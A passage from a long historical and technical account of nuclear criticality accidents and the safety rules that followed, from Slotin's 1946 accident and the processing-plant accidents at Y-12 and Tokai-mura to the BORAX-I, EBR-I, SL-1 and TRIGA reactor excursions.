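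Heat ends the first burst in an assembly like this. In the simplest model, k drops about as far below prompt critical as it had been above, which still leaves it above ordinary critical. The power falls from its peak to a plateau, where delayed neutrons keep the reaction going until someone separates the parts. Slotin separated them within about half a second. Daghlian probably took several seconds, which would explain why his excursion was larger.

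Schreiber doubted that machinery would have done better, because the neutrons had increased too fast for any safety device he had seen at Los Alamos. He also worried that the same burst in a remotely controlled assembly might have turned into a real explosion unless a safety device could pull it apart quickly, as he said Slotin had done in this case.

### What the two men lacked

Neither man died because he misjudged how close his assembly was to critical. Daghlian read his counters correctly and was withdrawing the brick when he dropped it. Slotin had his monitors running and had done the procedure many times. A more accurate figure for the number of neutrons released per plutonium fission would not have helped either of them.

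Daghlian and Slotin each held a piece of reflector above a nearly critical core, which was dangerous because gravity would complete the assembly if they let go. The Dragon's slug also fell into its assembly, but it passed through and out. At Chicago Pile-1, the weighted safety rods fell in and shut the pile down. Daghlian and Slotin had only their grip to keep the parts apart, and they stood where the radiation was strongest.

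Slotin did have one mechanical barrier. Schreiber's report lists wedges, meant to keep the shell from dropping if it slipped, as a safety device that failed. Wellerstein (2016), in *The blue flash*, and Oettingen describe a spacer that Slotin took out just before the accident. If they are right, Slotin had removed the barrier because it held the shell too far open for the demonstration, so it did not fail.

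Hutchinson and colleagues warn against calling this work sloppy, noting that thousands of troops were dying every day in 1945 and that the experimenters were doing something new. That is a reasonable defense of the leaking box in June, but it is weaker for Daghlian, who was working after the surrender, and it hardly applies to the unscheduled demonstration in May 1946.

### The warnings and the first rule

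People at the laboratory knew that the work was dangerous. Enrico Fermi told Slotin that he would be "dead within a year" if he continued, according to The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016). The leaking box had shown what could happen to people standing near an assembly that had no quick way to shut down. In 1946 the laboratory moved its critical experiments to the remote Pajarito Canyon so that an accident would not irradiate anyone except the experimenters, who still worked close to the assembly.

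Malenfant mentions one new rule after Daghlian's death, a ban on doing hazardous experiments alone. Slotin obeyed it. Daghlian had been alone, so the rule addressed that part of his accident, but it still let experimenters work by hand beside a reflector that could fall. It may have done some harm on May 21, since it gave people a reason to be in the room. Graves needed to watch, but Schreiber thought that anyone without a part in the experiment should have left.

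A second person makes an experiment safer only if that person objects to hazardous procedures. Schreiber noted that most of those present knew enough to protest but none did, and he concluded that their silence made them as responsible as Slotin. He did not think new rules would prevent accidents, because the group had "nominally complied with" the old ones. He wanted several people to review each plan in advance, each able to veto it, and observers whose only job was to stop any procedure that looked hazardous. He also proposed moving people to other work as soon as they stopped being nervous.

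Malenfant called management "negligent" in 1996, decades after the accidents, in an exercise that described them in the format of a modern incident report. Schreiber, who was there, argued strongly against trying to establish legal responsibility.

### The core and Bikini

The laboratory intended to send the core, later known as the "demon core", to the tests at Bikini. But Wellerstein found a letter, written while Slotin was still alive, in which the director, Norris Bradbury, said that only two cores would go out at first. The one from the accident was "still a little hot", and Bradbury planned to save it for the last test, if he needed it at all. The letter casts doubt on the story, repeated in APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014), that the core was exploded at Bikini soon after Slotin's death.

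The Navy and Army canceled that test. Glenn McDuff, a retired Los Alamos scientist who had studied the first eight cores, told Wellerstein that the laboratory melted this core down and reused the plutonium in another. The New Yorker dates the melting to the summer of 1946.

### A quarter of a mile

After Slotin's accident the laboratory suspended all assembly by hand until it had built a remote-control facility. A memo from the time recommended "more liberal use of the inverse-square law". Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so moving from three feet away to a quarter of a mile cuts the dose by a factor of nearly 200,000, even without shielding from air or walls.

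Hutchinson and colleagues list the requirements that followed. Operators had to work remotely unless it would take several independent, improbable accidents at once to make an assembly critical. They had to predict the critical point from subcritical measurements, bring the parts together slowly enough for a person to react, and follow written procedures. Each assembly needed two independent devices that could take it apart.

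The usual machine for this work is a vertical lift, which raises the lower part of the assembly toward an upper part resting on a fixed support. If the power fails or the scram trips, gravity pulls the lower part down and the reaction stops. The main change was where the operators stood, since Frisch's group had already used much of this design for the hydride experiments.

Excursions continued, as these examples from Los Alamos show:

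| Date | Assembly | Operators | Fissions | Largest dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1945 | Dragon | behind a wall | 6 × 10¹⁵ | under 25 rep |
| June 1945 | uranium cubes in water | in the room | 3–4 × 10¹⁶ | 66 rep |
| August 1945 | plutonium, tungsten carbide | at the assembly | 1 × 10¹⁶ | 510 rem |
| May 1946 | plutonium, beryllium | at the assembly | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 2,100 rem |
| February 1951 | two uranium cylinders in water | remote | 1 × 10¹⁷ | none |
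| April 1952 | uranium plates | remote | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | none |
| July 1956 | uranium foil and graphite | remote | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | none |

The largest dose in the table came from the smallest excursion, and no one received a dose from the largest. The 1951 excursion produced over thirty times as many fissions as Slotin's. Hugh Paxton, who worked at Pajarito in those decades, recalled in his foreword to the review by McLaughlin and colleagues that the person at the controls during the first of these accidents exclaimed "a disaster!" It had no consequences for anyone because the assembly was a quarter of a mile away.

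The operators still made mistakes, and their safety devices could still behave unexpectedly. In 1951 the scram itself caused the excursion. It pulled one uranium cylinder up through the water, which brought it level with the other, and the rush of water swung the two closer together. In 1952 two people independently miscalculated how many uranium plates they could safely put together. The regulations required a 1/M plot, which would have shown that eleven was too many, but nobody had drawn one. Distance protected the operators both times, without anyone having to foresee what would go wrong.

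It could not protect people while they were building an assembly, which someone still had to do by hand. On June 17, 1997, an experimenter at Sarov, the Russian weapons laboratory, was alone with a lift machine, stacking copper shells around a uranium core. He was an expert repeating an experiment from 1972, but he had copied the outer diameter of the copper from the old logbook as 265 mm instead of 205, so the reflector he built was much too thick. As he was placing the first upper shell, it dropped onto the core.

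The first burst was about the size of Slotin's whole excursion. The scram dropped the table, but both parts of the assembly were on it and fell together. The experimenter saw the flash, left the room and closed the door. He died within three days. Nobody could safely go in to separate the parts, and the uranium settled at about 480 watts and 865°C. It did not explode, though Schreiber had feared that such an assembly might. The reaction continued for six and a half days, until a crew lifted most of the uranium off the stand with a remotely operated vacuum gripper.

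## Criticality accidents in processing plants and the rules that followed

After Slotin's death, the experimenters at Los Alamos worked a quarter of a mile from their assemblies. Plant workers who dissolved and purified the same uranium and plutonium still worked within arm's reach of the material, because nobody intended it to come close to critical there.

McLaughlin and colleagues count 60 criticality accidents up to 1999, 38 during experiments or in research reactors and 22 in processing plants. The plant accidents killed nine people, and three survivors lost limbs. Eighteen of the 22 happened in rooms where people worked without shielding. Twenty-one involved solutions or slurries. The other happened in Siberia in 1978, when two operators put four plutonium ingots into a container meant for one. None of the 22 involved powders, storage or transport. According to the NCSD Education Committee's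 *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2006), everyone who died had been within about a meter of the material.

Fifteen of the plant accidents happened between 1957 and 1965, when the United States and the Soviet Union were expanding production quickly. For decades Western specialists knew of only some of the plant accidents. *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1997), a Los Alamos training manual, reprints a 1990 bulletin that gave the worldwide total as eight, although twelve more had already happened in Soviet plants.

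### Why liquids are hard to keep subcritical

Water is a moderator, so uranium or plutonium dissolved in it has a much smaller critical mass than the metal. These are approximate minimum values from Schlesser's manual, for spheres and for very long cylinders:

| Material | Critical mass, bare | Critical mass, in water | Critical diameter, bare | Critical diameter, in water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
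| Uranium metal (93% enriched) | 50 kg | 25 kg | 11.5 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Uranium solution (93% enriched) | 1.6 kg | 0.8 kg | 21.5 cm | 14.2 cm |
| Plutonium metal | 10.2 kg | 5.8 kg | 6.0 cm | 4.6 cm |
| Plutonium solution | 1.0 kg | 0.5 kg | 21.0 cm | 13.0 cm |

Dissolving highly enriched uranium cuts its critical mass about thirtyfold. The critical mass is smallest at about 50 grams of uranium-235 per liter. In a more dilute solution, the hydrogen in the water absorbs too many neutrons and the critical mass rises. Below about 11 grams per liter, no amount of solution can go critical. Adding water to a tank can therefore make it more or less dangerous, depending on the concentration of the solution.

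A fissile solution can also become critical when its shape changes. At Los Alamos in December 1958, a tank held a layer of plutonium-rich solvent 203 mm thick, floating on a weaker solution. The layer would have been critical at 210 mm. When an operator switched on the stirrer, the moving liquid thickened the middle of the layer and took it past prompt critical in about a second. A few seconds later, the stirrer had mixed the layers enough that the tank could not go critical again. The operator, who was looking in through a sight glass, received about 12,000 rem and died 36 hours later.

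Chemical processes can concentrate plutonium without anyone noticing. At Windscale in England in 1970, workers were passing solution through a tank at 6 to 7 grams of plutonium per liter, too dilute to go critical in any quantity. But a deep U-shaped trap, meant to keep contamination from flowing backward, had kept about 39 liters of solvent in the tank. The solvent took up a little plutonium from each batch, for months or perhaps years, until it contained 55 grams per liter. The resulting criticality excursion was small and hurt nobody.

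### A drum at Oak Ridge, 1958

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge recovered highly enriched uranium from scrap. In June 1958, staff were restarting one building in stages after an inventory shutdown. One wing was already processing uranyl nitrate, a uranium solution, while crews in the next wing were still testing three storage pipes for leaks by filling them with water. The pipes were 5 inches across, too narrow for the solution to go critical in them.

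A valve between the wings had not closed fully, and solution began leaking into one of the pipes in the early hours of June 16. The night supervisor twice found solution in a glass standpipe nearby and had it drained. Witnesses disagreed about whether he told the supervisor who relieved him, and nobody logged it. Another supervisor, who arrived at 8:00 to oversee the leak tests, saw no need to check the levels in pipes that a crew had just cleaned.

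Early that afternoon the operators drained the pipes into a 55-gallon drum, and the pipe containing uranium emptied first. A man with six years of experience in uranium processing stood beside the drum to watch for anything unusual. Nobody knows why he didn't notice the yellow liquid pouring in. He noticed yellow-brown fumes, stepped away, and within seconds saw a blue flash.

McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that the drum then held about 56 liters, containing 2.1 kg of uranium-235, in a pool 55 cm across and 23 cm deep. In one of the 5-inch pipes, the same liquid would have formed a column 4.4 meters long and stayed subcritical. Water kept running into the drum, and for about 11 minutes it increased the reactivity, presumably because a deeper pool loses a smaller share of its neutrons. Further water then lowered the reactivity by diluting the uranium, and the reaction died out after about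 20 minutes. Five people received between 298 and 461 rem, and three others received less. The alarm had sounded almost at once, and McLaughlin and colleagues credit the prompt evacuation with saving at least one life.

Shielding could protect people from much larger excursions. At a plant in Idaho in October 1959, an operator accidentally started a siphon that carried uranium solution out of narrow pipes into a large waste tank. The tank produced 4 × 10¹⁹ fissions, about thirty times as many as the drum had, but thick walls stopped nearly all of the direct radiation. Radioactive material in the air still gave one person 50 rem during the evacuation. That dose is hard to reconcile with McLaughlin and colleagues' general statement that no accident in a shielded plant caused doses above current occupational limits.

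### Tokai-mura, 1999

The fuel company JCO used a small building at Tokai-mura, northeast of Tokyo, for occasional special orders. In September 1999, three workers were preparing uranyl nitrate there for an experimental reactor. The uranium was enriched to 18.8%, while the company's main business was fuel enriched to 5% or less.

Under the licensed procedure, workers dissolved uranium oxide powder in a dissolution tank, in batches of at most 2.4 kg of uranium, and mixed the solution in tall, narrow columns. According to the IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999), JCO changed the procedure in 1996, without the regulator's permission, to let workers dissolve the powder in steel buckets. The three men used the buckets, but they also skipped the columns and poured the solution through a funnel into a precipitation tank. The columns' drain was about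 10 cm above the floor, which made it awkward to fill the product bottles, while the tank had a stirrer and was easier to empty. The tank was 45 cm across, with a jacket of cooling water around its lower half.

They poured in four batches on September 29 and began pouring the seventh at about 10:35 the next morning. The radiation alarms sounded before they had finished. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999) puts the amount in the tank at about 16.6 kg of uranium, nearly seven times the limit.

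The man holding the funnel received an estimated 16 to 20 gray equivalents, roughly 1,600 to 2,000 rem, and died after 82 days. The man pouring received 6 to 10 and died after 210 days. Their supervisor, at a desk a few meters away, received 1 to 4.5 and left the hospital after almost three months.

After the first burst, the tank stayed critical for about 19 hours, and the accident produced a total of 2.5 × 10¹⁸ fissions, according to *Summary of the JCO Criticality Accident in Tokai-mura and a Dose Assessment* (Tanaka, 2001). The average power was only about one kilowatt, like that of a small electric heater. But four and a half hours into the accident, the dose rate at the site boundary nearest to a house was about 5 millisieverts (0.5 rem) an hour. The authorities evacuated 161 people and advised some 310,000 to stay indoors.

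Specialists modeled the tank on a computer and concluded, after about an hour, that water in the cooling jacket was reflecting neutrons back into the solution. Draining the jacket might stop the reaction, and workers could reach its pipes from outside the building. They began at 2:35 in the morning, taking short turns. Opening a drain valve released only a little water, so they broke the pipe. The power dropped to about a quarter of its previous level and stayed there. They then forced argon through the pipe to push out the remaining water, and the reaction stopped at about 6:15. Afterward a crew pumped 17 liters of boric acid solution into the tank to absorb neutrons and keep it subcritical.

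### Ignorance, equipment or procedure

McLaughlin and colleagues found no new physical phenomenon in any of the 22 plant accidents. They attribute none solely to equipment failure and none to a faulty calculation by a criticality specialist. They judge that human actions were the dominant cause of every accident, and that supervisors, senior managers and regulators always shared the responsibility.

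That verdict is fair to the theory of chain reactions, but it understates how little people knew about particular vessels. At Mayak, the Soviet plutonium complex in the Urals, the staff had no directly applicable measurements for the large tanks they used. After two accidents, they set up an experiment to get some. On January 2, 1958, three of the experimenters unbolted a vessel and lifted it to pour out the remaining solution by hand and avoid a tedious draining procedure. The solution went critical because their bodies reflected neutrons and the liquid changed shape as they moved it. All three died within a week. Although they were the plant's own criticality experimenters, they did not realize how much a change of shape could matter, which McLaughlin and colleagues list among the causes.

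An accident in Idaho in 1978 exposed a different gap. Safety analysts had concentrated on the neutron physics and misjudged how the plant could fail. Four years earlier, they had recognized that uranium might build up in a processing column if one of the chemicals feeding it became too dilute, but they wrongly assumed that the flow of that chemical would also have to stop. A water valve then leaked for about a month, diluting the chemical, and about 10 kg of uranium collected where there was normally less than 1 kg.

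The physics behind the Tokai-mura accident had been understood for decades, but the workers in the room had not learned it. The American regulator, the NRC (2000), found that two of the three had never run the process before and the third had only a few months' experience. It thought that basic criticality training would very probably have prevented the accident. The Japanese licensing review had ruled out a criticality accident there, so the building had no criticality alarm system, and the Japanese regulator had made no inspections since 1992. But ignorance was only part of the problem at JCO. Company spokesmen told the press that they had not submitted the bucket procedure because they knew the regulator would reject it.

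### Shape before rules

Designers prefer to prevent criticality through the shape of the vessel, which they call safe or favorable geometry, because a limit on mass works only if people measure, record and pour correctly every time. The width of a pipe doesn't depend on anyone reading a log correctly. As the table of critical sizes shows, dissolving uranium or plutonium reduces the critical mass but increases the critical diameter. A pipe that is narrow enough for the worst concentration is safe at every concentration, however long it is.

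Plants were slow to adopt safer vessels. Nearly all Soviet process vessels had unfavorable shapes before the first accident in 1953, because large tanks allowed more production. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95% of them. Los Alamos already planned to replace its large plutonium tanks when the stirrer accident happened. A safety committee had reviewed the area a month earlier and judged that written rules, which had worked for more than seven years, would be enough for the six to eight months until the new equipment was ready. After the accident, the laboratory installed that equipment in about six weeks.

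Narrow vessels prevent criticality only under certain conditions. Los Alamos commonly used 6-inch pipes, about 15 cm across. That is well below the 21 cm critical diameter for a bare pipe of plutonium solution, but a pipe surrounded by thick water can go critical at 13 cm. Several pipes close together can also go critical by exchanging neutrons. And a narrow vessel protects only the liquid inside it. At Y-12 the operators emptied safe pipes into a drum, and at Tokai-mura the workers never used the safe columns.

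### Two unlikely changes

Because no single control is perfect, specialists adopted the double-contingency principle. The first American criticality standard, in 1964, recommended that no accident be possible without "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes" in the conditions on which safety depended. For a tank of weak solution, the two changes might be a large error in the concentration and the failure of a separate monitor that would have caught it.

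All three adjectives matter. Each of the 22 plant accidents had more than one cause, so a rule that only counted failures would not have prevented them. At Y-12 one valve leaked, another was open, and nobody recorded a warning, but none of these is rare in a plant. Hugh Paxton, who worked on the 1964 standard, warned in 1972 that designers should hardly ever treat a mistake in a chemical record as unlikely, because people so often misplace decimal points. At Tokai-mura the mass limit and the narrow columns were not independent protections, because the workers bypassed both with a single decision to mix the whole order in the wide tank.

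Schlesser's manual includes a 1995 paper by Thomas McLaughlin, the accident review's lead author, which points out that double contingency is only a recommendation. The American standard requires that a process stay subcritical in normal operation and in every credible abnormal condition. McLaughlin warned specialists not to delude themselves by "counting contingencies and stopping at two".

### Checking the calculation

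Analysts usually show that a process will stay subcritical by calculating k on a computer. They first test the program on benchmarks, which are well-documented experiments in which material went critical. Paxton describes one test on an early experiment with cubes of a uranium compound and plastic. The program gave a k of 0.999, very close to the correct value of 1.

The average error over many benchmarks is the program's bias. A common rule for a new design is

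k + Δk ≤ 1 − b − m

where k is the calculated value, Δk the combined uncertainty in the calculation and the bias, b the amount by which the program tends to underestimate k, and m an added margin, often 0.05, for errors that the benchmarks may not reveal. If the program tends to overestimate k, analysts normally set b to zero and take no credit for it.

Suppose a program calculates an average k of 0.994 for a set of critical benchmarks, so that b is 0.006. With a margin of 0.05, the limit is 0.944. An analyst calculates a k of 0.925 for a new tank, with an uncertainty of 0.009. The total is 0.934, so the tank passes. With water around the outside, the same tank has a calculated k of 0.941 and a total of 0.950. It fails even though the calculated k is below 1, and the designer has to make the tank narrower or show that flooding is not credible.

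McLaughlin objected to using a fixed ceiling on k, such as 0.95, as a general measure of safety. Some universities keep natural uranium rods in tanks of ordinary water for teaching. The k of these tanks can exceed 0.98, but no arrangement of the rods can go critical. Two weapon parts might each have a k far below 0.80 and still go well past critical when they are put together.

The margin in k is also small compared with the mistakes people make. Schlesser's manual gives a rule of thumb that doubling the material in a compact assembly raises k by about 25%. A reserve of 0.05 therefore covers between 15 and 20% excess mass, which is enough for an error in a cross section but not for seven batches in a tank meant for one.

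Validation is hardest where benchmarks are scarce. Measurements are plentiful for ordinary power reactor fuel, enriched to 5% or less, and for weapons material, at about 93%. McLaughlin and colleagues compared the Tokai-mura tank with critical-mass curves for 2, 3, 5, 30.3 and 93% enrichment. The tank's uranium, at 18.8%, fell in the wide gap between the 5% and 30.3% curves. Developers of several new reactors want fuel from the same gap, enriched to between 5 and 20%. When analysts have no closely matching experiment, they calculate how strongly k depends on each cross section in the new design and in existing experiments, and rely most on the experiments where k depends on them in a similar way. An experiment with 93% enriched uranium can test the data for uranium-235 but hardly tests the data for uranium-238, which makes up most of the new fuel. If no experiment tests an important cross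 section well enough, analysts must add a larger margin or have a new critical experiment run.

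## Runaway tests and accidents in small reactors, 1954–1961

Benchmark experiments run almost exactly at critical, so they give no information about a reactor well past prompt critical. In that range, the outcome depends on how fast heat leaves the fuel and what it does to the water or metal nearby. Engineers had very little data on this in the early 1950s. Much of what they learned came from the National Reactor Testing Station in the Idaho desert, where one small reactor blew up in a planned test in 1954, another partly melted during an experiment in 1955, and a third exploded in 1961 and killed its crew.

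### Would boiling stop a runaway?

An accident at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, suggested the first test. On June 2, 1952, a worker there started to lift the central control rod out of a small experimental assembly that was full of water. McLaughlin and colleagues report that four people received doses of up to 136 rep. The reaction ended by itself in about 0.6 seconds because the plastic that held the uranium swelled and bubbled, pushing most of the water out.

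This was almost certainly the accident that caught the attention of Argonne scientist Samuel Untermyer. According to Idaho National Laboratory (2024), most engineers expected steam bubbles to make a reactor behave erratically and perhaps overheat. Untermyer thought bubbles would shut down a reactor that used water as its moderator.

Argonne built BORAX-I in 1953 to find out whether a reactor would limit its own power after a sudden increase in reactivity. *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* (Dietrich, 1955) describes an open tank four feet across, partly buried, with thin plates of uranium and aluminum in the water. Springs shot the central control rod down out of the core in less than a quarter of a second. The operators, half a mile away, let the reactor run for 1 to 20 seconds before a timer inserted the other rods. Each 1% of the core's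 water that turned to steam was calculated to lower k by 0.27%.

They increased the reactivity in steps, judging each one safe by extrapolating from the last. With the water already at its boiling point, they reached an excess reactivity of 2.1%, about three dollars, and a period of 5 milliseconds. Boiling stopped every excursion, as Untermyer had expected. The most violent ones threw water thirty feet into the air and bent the fuel plates until the control rods jammed, but the hottest plate reached only about 340°C, far below aluminum's melting point of 660°C.

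Cold water was a harder test, because the fuel has to heat it to boiling before steam can slow the reaction. The group ran a milder series with cold water in 1954, then decided to destroy BORAX-I, since it was due for replacement anyway. They chose a control rod worth about 4% in reactivity and expected that removing it would just begin to melt the fuel.

| | Predicted | Measured, July 22, 1954 |
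|---|---|---|
| Reactor period | 2.0–2.5 milliseconds | 2.6 milliseconds |
| Energy released | 80 megawatt-seconds | 135 megawatt-seconds |
| Melting | about 4% of the fuel plates | most of the core |

The tank burst, and the explosion threw the 2,200-pound control rod mechanism about 30 feet into the air. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Walter Zinn, Argonne's director, shouted to an operator to put the rods back in.

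The neutron physics was good. Prompt neutrons in BORAX-I lived for about 0.000065 seconds, and the group had calculated that steam would begin to act when the rod had supplied about 80% of its reactivity. An excess of 3.26% gives

T ≈ 0.000065 / (0.0326 − 0.0070) ≈ 2.5 milliseconds,

very close to the measured period. The energy was 1.7 times the prediction because the group had extrapolated it from what Dietrich calls "very meager" data on cold water. In an excursion with a period of 15 or 20 milliseconds, the center of a fuel plate is only a few percent hotter than its surface. At 2.6 milliseconds, by calculation, the center heats up more than twice as much as the surface. Only the surface makes steam, so the metal inside was melting before boiling could do much.

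After the final test, Dietrich showed that its energy and those of the milder tests fall roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic plot, if one first subtracts 4 megawatt-seconds for heating the plates to the boiling point. The fit does not show that the result could have been predicted, because he already knew the result when he drew the line and admitted that the size of the correction was somewhat arbitrary.

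Nobody had the data to predict the explosion itself. A damaged pressure gauge indicated at least 6,000 psi, and probably more than 10,000, in a tank designed for 125. High-speed film showed a flash of light that went out before any debris appeared, so the chain reaction had ended before the core flew apart. Dietrich thought steam alone might explain the blast, but could not rule out a chemical reaction between molten aluminum and water. The damage was equivalent to that from 6 to 17 pounds of TNT, although fission had released as much energy as about 70 pounds.

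The group had waited a day for wind that would carry any debris over empty desert in case they were wrong. Nobody at the control trailer received a significant dose.

### EBR-I and the bending rods

The Experimental Breeder Reactor, EBR-I, had no moderator, so fast neutrons sustained the reaction. A liquid alloy of sodium and potassium cooled its enriched uranium core, which was about the size of a football, according to Idaho National Laboratory. The reactor's operators had noticed that a quick rise in power sometimes raised k. They could not explain this positive feedback, so they planned an experiment to measure it.

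On November 29, 1955, the experimenters started the reactor at about 11 watts with the coolant barely moving and let the power grow with a period of about a minute. They planned to stop at 1,500 kilowatts or when the power was doubling every second. After about five minutes the period began to shorten, as they had expected. When it was time to stop, an assistant misunderstood the operator's instruction and inserted slow-moving control rods instead of using the fast shutdown. The operator then reached over and pushed the fast-shutdown button.

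The first rods held the power back only briefly, because the warming fuel restored the lost reactivity in about half a second. The button released a heavy cup of natural uranium that surrounded the core and reflected neutrons into it. The reaction stopped when the cup dropped. The power had peaked at roughly 9 megawatts, and about half of the core had reached the melting point of uranium.

EBR-I never became prompt critical. By later calculation, its reactivity peaked at about 84 cents, and the fuel melted because the power rose so high with almost no cooling. The fast shutdown, which dropped the cup, came late, but without it the reactor would have passed prompt critical within about a tenth of a second of the first melting. The molten fuel would eventually have spread out and ended the reaction, but only after releasing at least 25 megawatt-seconds instead of about 14.

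The experiment also did not produce its main measurement. The fuel thermometer on the fast recorder had apparently shorted out before the start and was measuring the coolant temperature. The power trace ran off the paper for about two seconds at the peak.

Argonne's explanation took several years. *A Mechanism Explaining The Instability Of EBR-I, Mark III* (1961) attributes the positive effect to bowing of the fuel rods. Each rod was hotter on the side that faced the center of the core, so that side lengthened more and the middle of the rod bent inward. This packed the uranium more tightly, fewer neutrons escaped, and k rose. A slower effect worked in the opposite direction: heat also distorted a thick plate at the end of the core, which spread the rods apart. In the 1955 test the fuel warmed much faster than the plate, so the bowing had time to act first. (The 1961 paper refers to a plate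 below the core, whereas Touran (2022), in a short account of the accident, puts it above.)

The reactor's theory described neutrons well enough, but the trouble came from metal rods that had room to move. Idaho National Laboratory describes a mechanical remedy in the new core of 1957, which had zirconium spacers and other features to hold the fuel rigid. Touran adds that designers of later reactors tended to fix fuel pins at the bottom and leave them free at the top, which avoids both effects.

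The explanation may still be incomplete. Lellouche (1975), in *The EBR-I Incident*, reanalyzed the meltdown and matched the data much better by assuming that the coolant also had a positive effect on reactivity late in the excursion. Argonne had built a more stable core without settling that question.

### One rod at SL-1

SL-1 was a small boiling-water power plant that the US Army was testing for use at remote bases. It produced 3 megawatts of heat and was meant to run for three years with little attention, so its designers loaded it with extra uranium and attached strips containing boron to absorb the surplus neutrons. The strips buckled and corroded, and the control rods tended to stick. By late 1960 the shutdown margin, the amount by which the reactor was subcritical with every rod in, was about 3%.

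The central rod alone was worth more than that. On the night of January 3, 1961, three men were reconnecting the rod drives after maintenance, a job that required lifting the central rod a few inches by hand. General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962) reconstructs the accident from the wreckage. Investigators found the rod jammed in its housing, 20 inches out. They estimated that the reactor had gone critical at 16.7 inches, so the last 3.3 inches had added about 2.4% in reactivity, or 3.4 dollars. If reactivity rose evenly over that distance, the reactor went prompt critical only about an inch after it went critical.

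The reactor's power rose with a period of about 4 milliseconds. It reached about 19,000 megawatts, more than six thousand times the reactor's rated power, before steam stopped the rise. The excursion released 130 megawatt-seconds, almost the same as in BORAX-I. Two of the men died at once and the third about two hours later.

BORAX-I had survived a period of 5 milliseconds without melting, and two differences help explain why SL-1 did so much worse at 4 milliseconds. SL-1's fuel had a thicker aluminum covering, 0.035 inches compared with about 0.020 in BORAX-I, which delayed the flow of heat to the water. The water was also cold, at about 35°C. General Electric's *Additional Analysis of the SL-1 Excursion* (1962) estimates that water already near boiling would have cut the peak power by a factor of ten.

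Most of the damage came from water slamming into the reactor vessel's lid, which the investigators had not expected. The steam reached only about 500 psi, but it drove a seven-foot column of water upward through two and a half feet of empty space. The water hit the lid at about 160 feet per second, producing pressures of up to 10,000 psi. The vessel tore loose from its pipes and rose nine feet before falling back. All of this motion used less than 1% of the energy released. The BORAX-I test seven years earlier could not have revealed the danger, because its open tank had no lid for the water to hit. According to General Electric, a completely full vessel probably would not have jumped, because the water would have had no room to gain speed.

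Nobody knows why the rod came up so far. Investigators ruled out a chemical explosive and a hydrogen explosion. They also built a replica with a rod of the same weight and, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*, had men of different strengths try to lift it. The men could easily raise it fast enough to cause the accident. General Electric concluded that someone had pulled the rod by hand, with less than full effort, but acknowledged that it had no positive proof.

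Thompson and Beckerley (1964), in *The Technology of Nuclear Reactor Safety*, count SL-1 as the third recorded accident that began when someone pulled out a control rod by hand. The 1952 accident at Argonne was one of the first two. Untermyer learned from it that bubbles can stop a chain reaction, which led to BORAX-I and to boiling-water reactors such as SL-1. No one recorded its other lesson, that a person should not be able to start a runaway by lifting one rod, and SL-1's designers repeated the flaw.

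General Electric recommended a rule that moving a single control mechanism should not be able to make a reactor critical, even with all the others in their "least reactive" position. If a designer could not reasonably meet this requirement, the design would need a written justification and special safeguards. The stuck-rod rule now requires operators of American power reactors to show that the reactor will stay shut down with its strongest rod fully withdrawn and all the others inserted, a test SL-1 would have failed by at least 2.4%.

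The rule protects people whether a rod sticks, a machine pulls it out or someone lifts it for an unknown reason. To apply it, operators need to know how much reactivity each rod controls, but they can measure that.

### TRIGA, a reactor that stops itself

BORAX-I and SL-1 both depended on steam to stop a runaway reaction, but it formed too late because heat first had to cross the fuel plate. In 1956 General Atomic, a new company in San Diego, gathered a group of physicists, including Edward Teller and Freeman Dyson, who took a different approach. They set out to design a research reactor that would remain safe even if someone suddenly removed all its control rods. Their reactor, TRIGA, first ran in 1958.

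TRIGA's designers put much of the moderator inside the fuel, which is a solid mixture of uranium and zirconium hydride. The hydrogen in the hydride slows neutrons. It heats up at the same instant as the uranium, so the feedback begins before heat reaches the water.

The hydrogen atoms vibrate within the zirconium crystal and can gain or lose vibrational energy only in steps of about 0.14 electron volts. In cold fuel, few atoms have enough vibrational energy to lose a step, so a slow neutron stays slow. In hot fuel, more atoms do, and a neutron that hits one may gain a whole step, which is several times the energy of a typical slow neutron. The faster neutron is less likely to split uranium-235 and more likely to leave the fuel rod and be lost in the surrounding water. This effect and the Doppler effect in uranium-238 together lower reactivity by about 0.0001 for every degree Celsius the fuel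 warms.

A simple calculation shows how this ends a pulse. Suppose the operator shoots out a rod worth two dollars, or 0.014, which puts the reactor 0.007 above prompt critical. The power rises until the fuel has warmed enough to cancel the 0.007:

0.007 / 0.0001 = 70°C

The power then falls about as quickly as it rose, and the fuel warms by roughly another 70°C while it falls. The average fuel temperature rises by about 140°C in all, or 280°C for a three-dollar pulse. The hottest spots warm more, but they normally stay well below the roughly 1,000°C at which escaping hydrogen could burst the fuel's metal covering.

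Many TRIGA reactors have produced thousands of such pulses. A typical pulse peaks at 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts, lasts about a hundredth of a second and releases 10 to 20 megawatt-seconds. General Atomic tested the prediction with progressively larger pulses, much as Argonne had done with BORAX-I. A large enough pulse would still overheat the fuel, so operators also limit how much reactivity a rod can add.

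In March 1960, Doppler feedback alone stopped a power surge in Alizé, a French reactor at Saclay, near Paris. An operator working alone withdrew a rod too far, giving the reactor a period of between a quarter and half a second. Someone had mistakenly switched off the device that should have responded to a short period, and the automatic shutdown at high power also failed. The power rose to nearly 10 megawatts in a reactor meant to run at 100 watts or less. As the slightly enriched fuel heated, its uranium-238 absorbed enough extra neutrons to bring the power down. Alizé was undamaged, and its operators learned of the excursion from the instruments of a neighboring reactor. BORAX-I and SL-1 used highly enriched fuel, which contained too little uranium-238 for this effect to protect them.

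### What happens past prompt critical

The measured excursions do not support the view, common in popular accounts, that a reactor explodes when it reaches prompt critical. The table includes Japan's Nuclear Safety Research Reactor, a large TRIGA-type reactor that began operating in 1975, and one of the SPERT reactors, which engineers in Idaho used to continue the work of BORAX-I. One dollar is 0.7%, except for EBR-I, where it was about 0.75%.

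| Reactor | Reactivity (dollars) | Shortest period | Energy (megawatt-seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-I, 1955 | 0.84 | about 0.3 s | 14 | about half the core melted |
| TRIGA, typical pulse | 2–3 | 3–9 ms | 10–20 | no damage |
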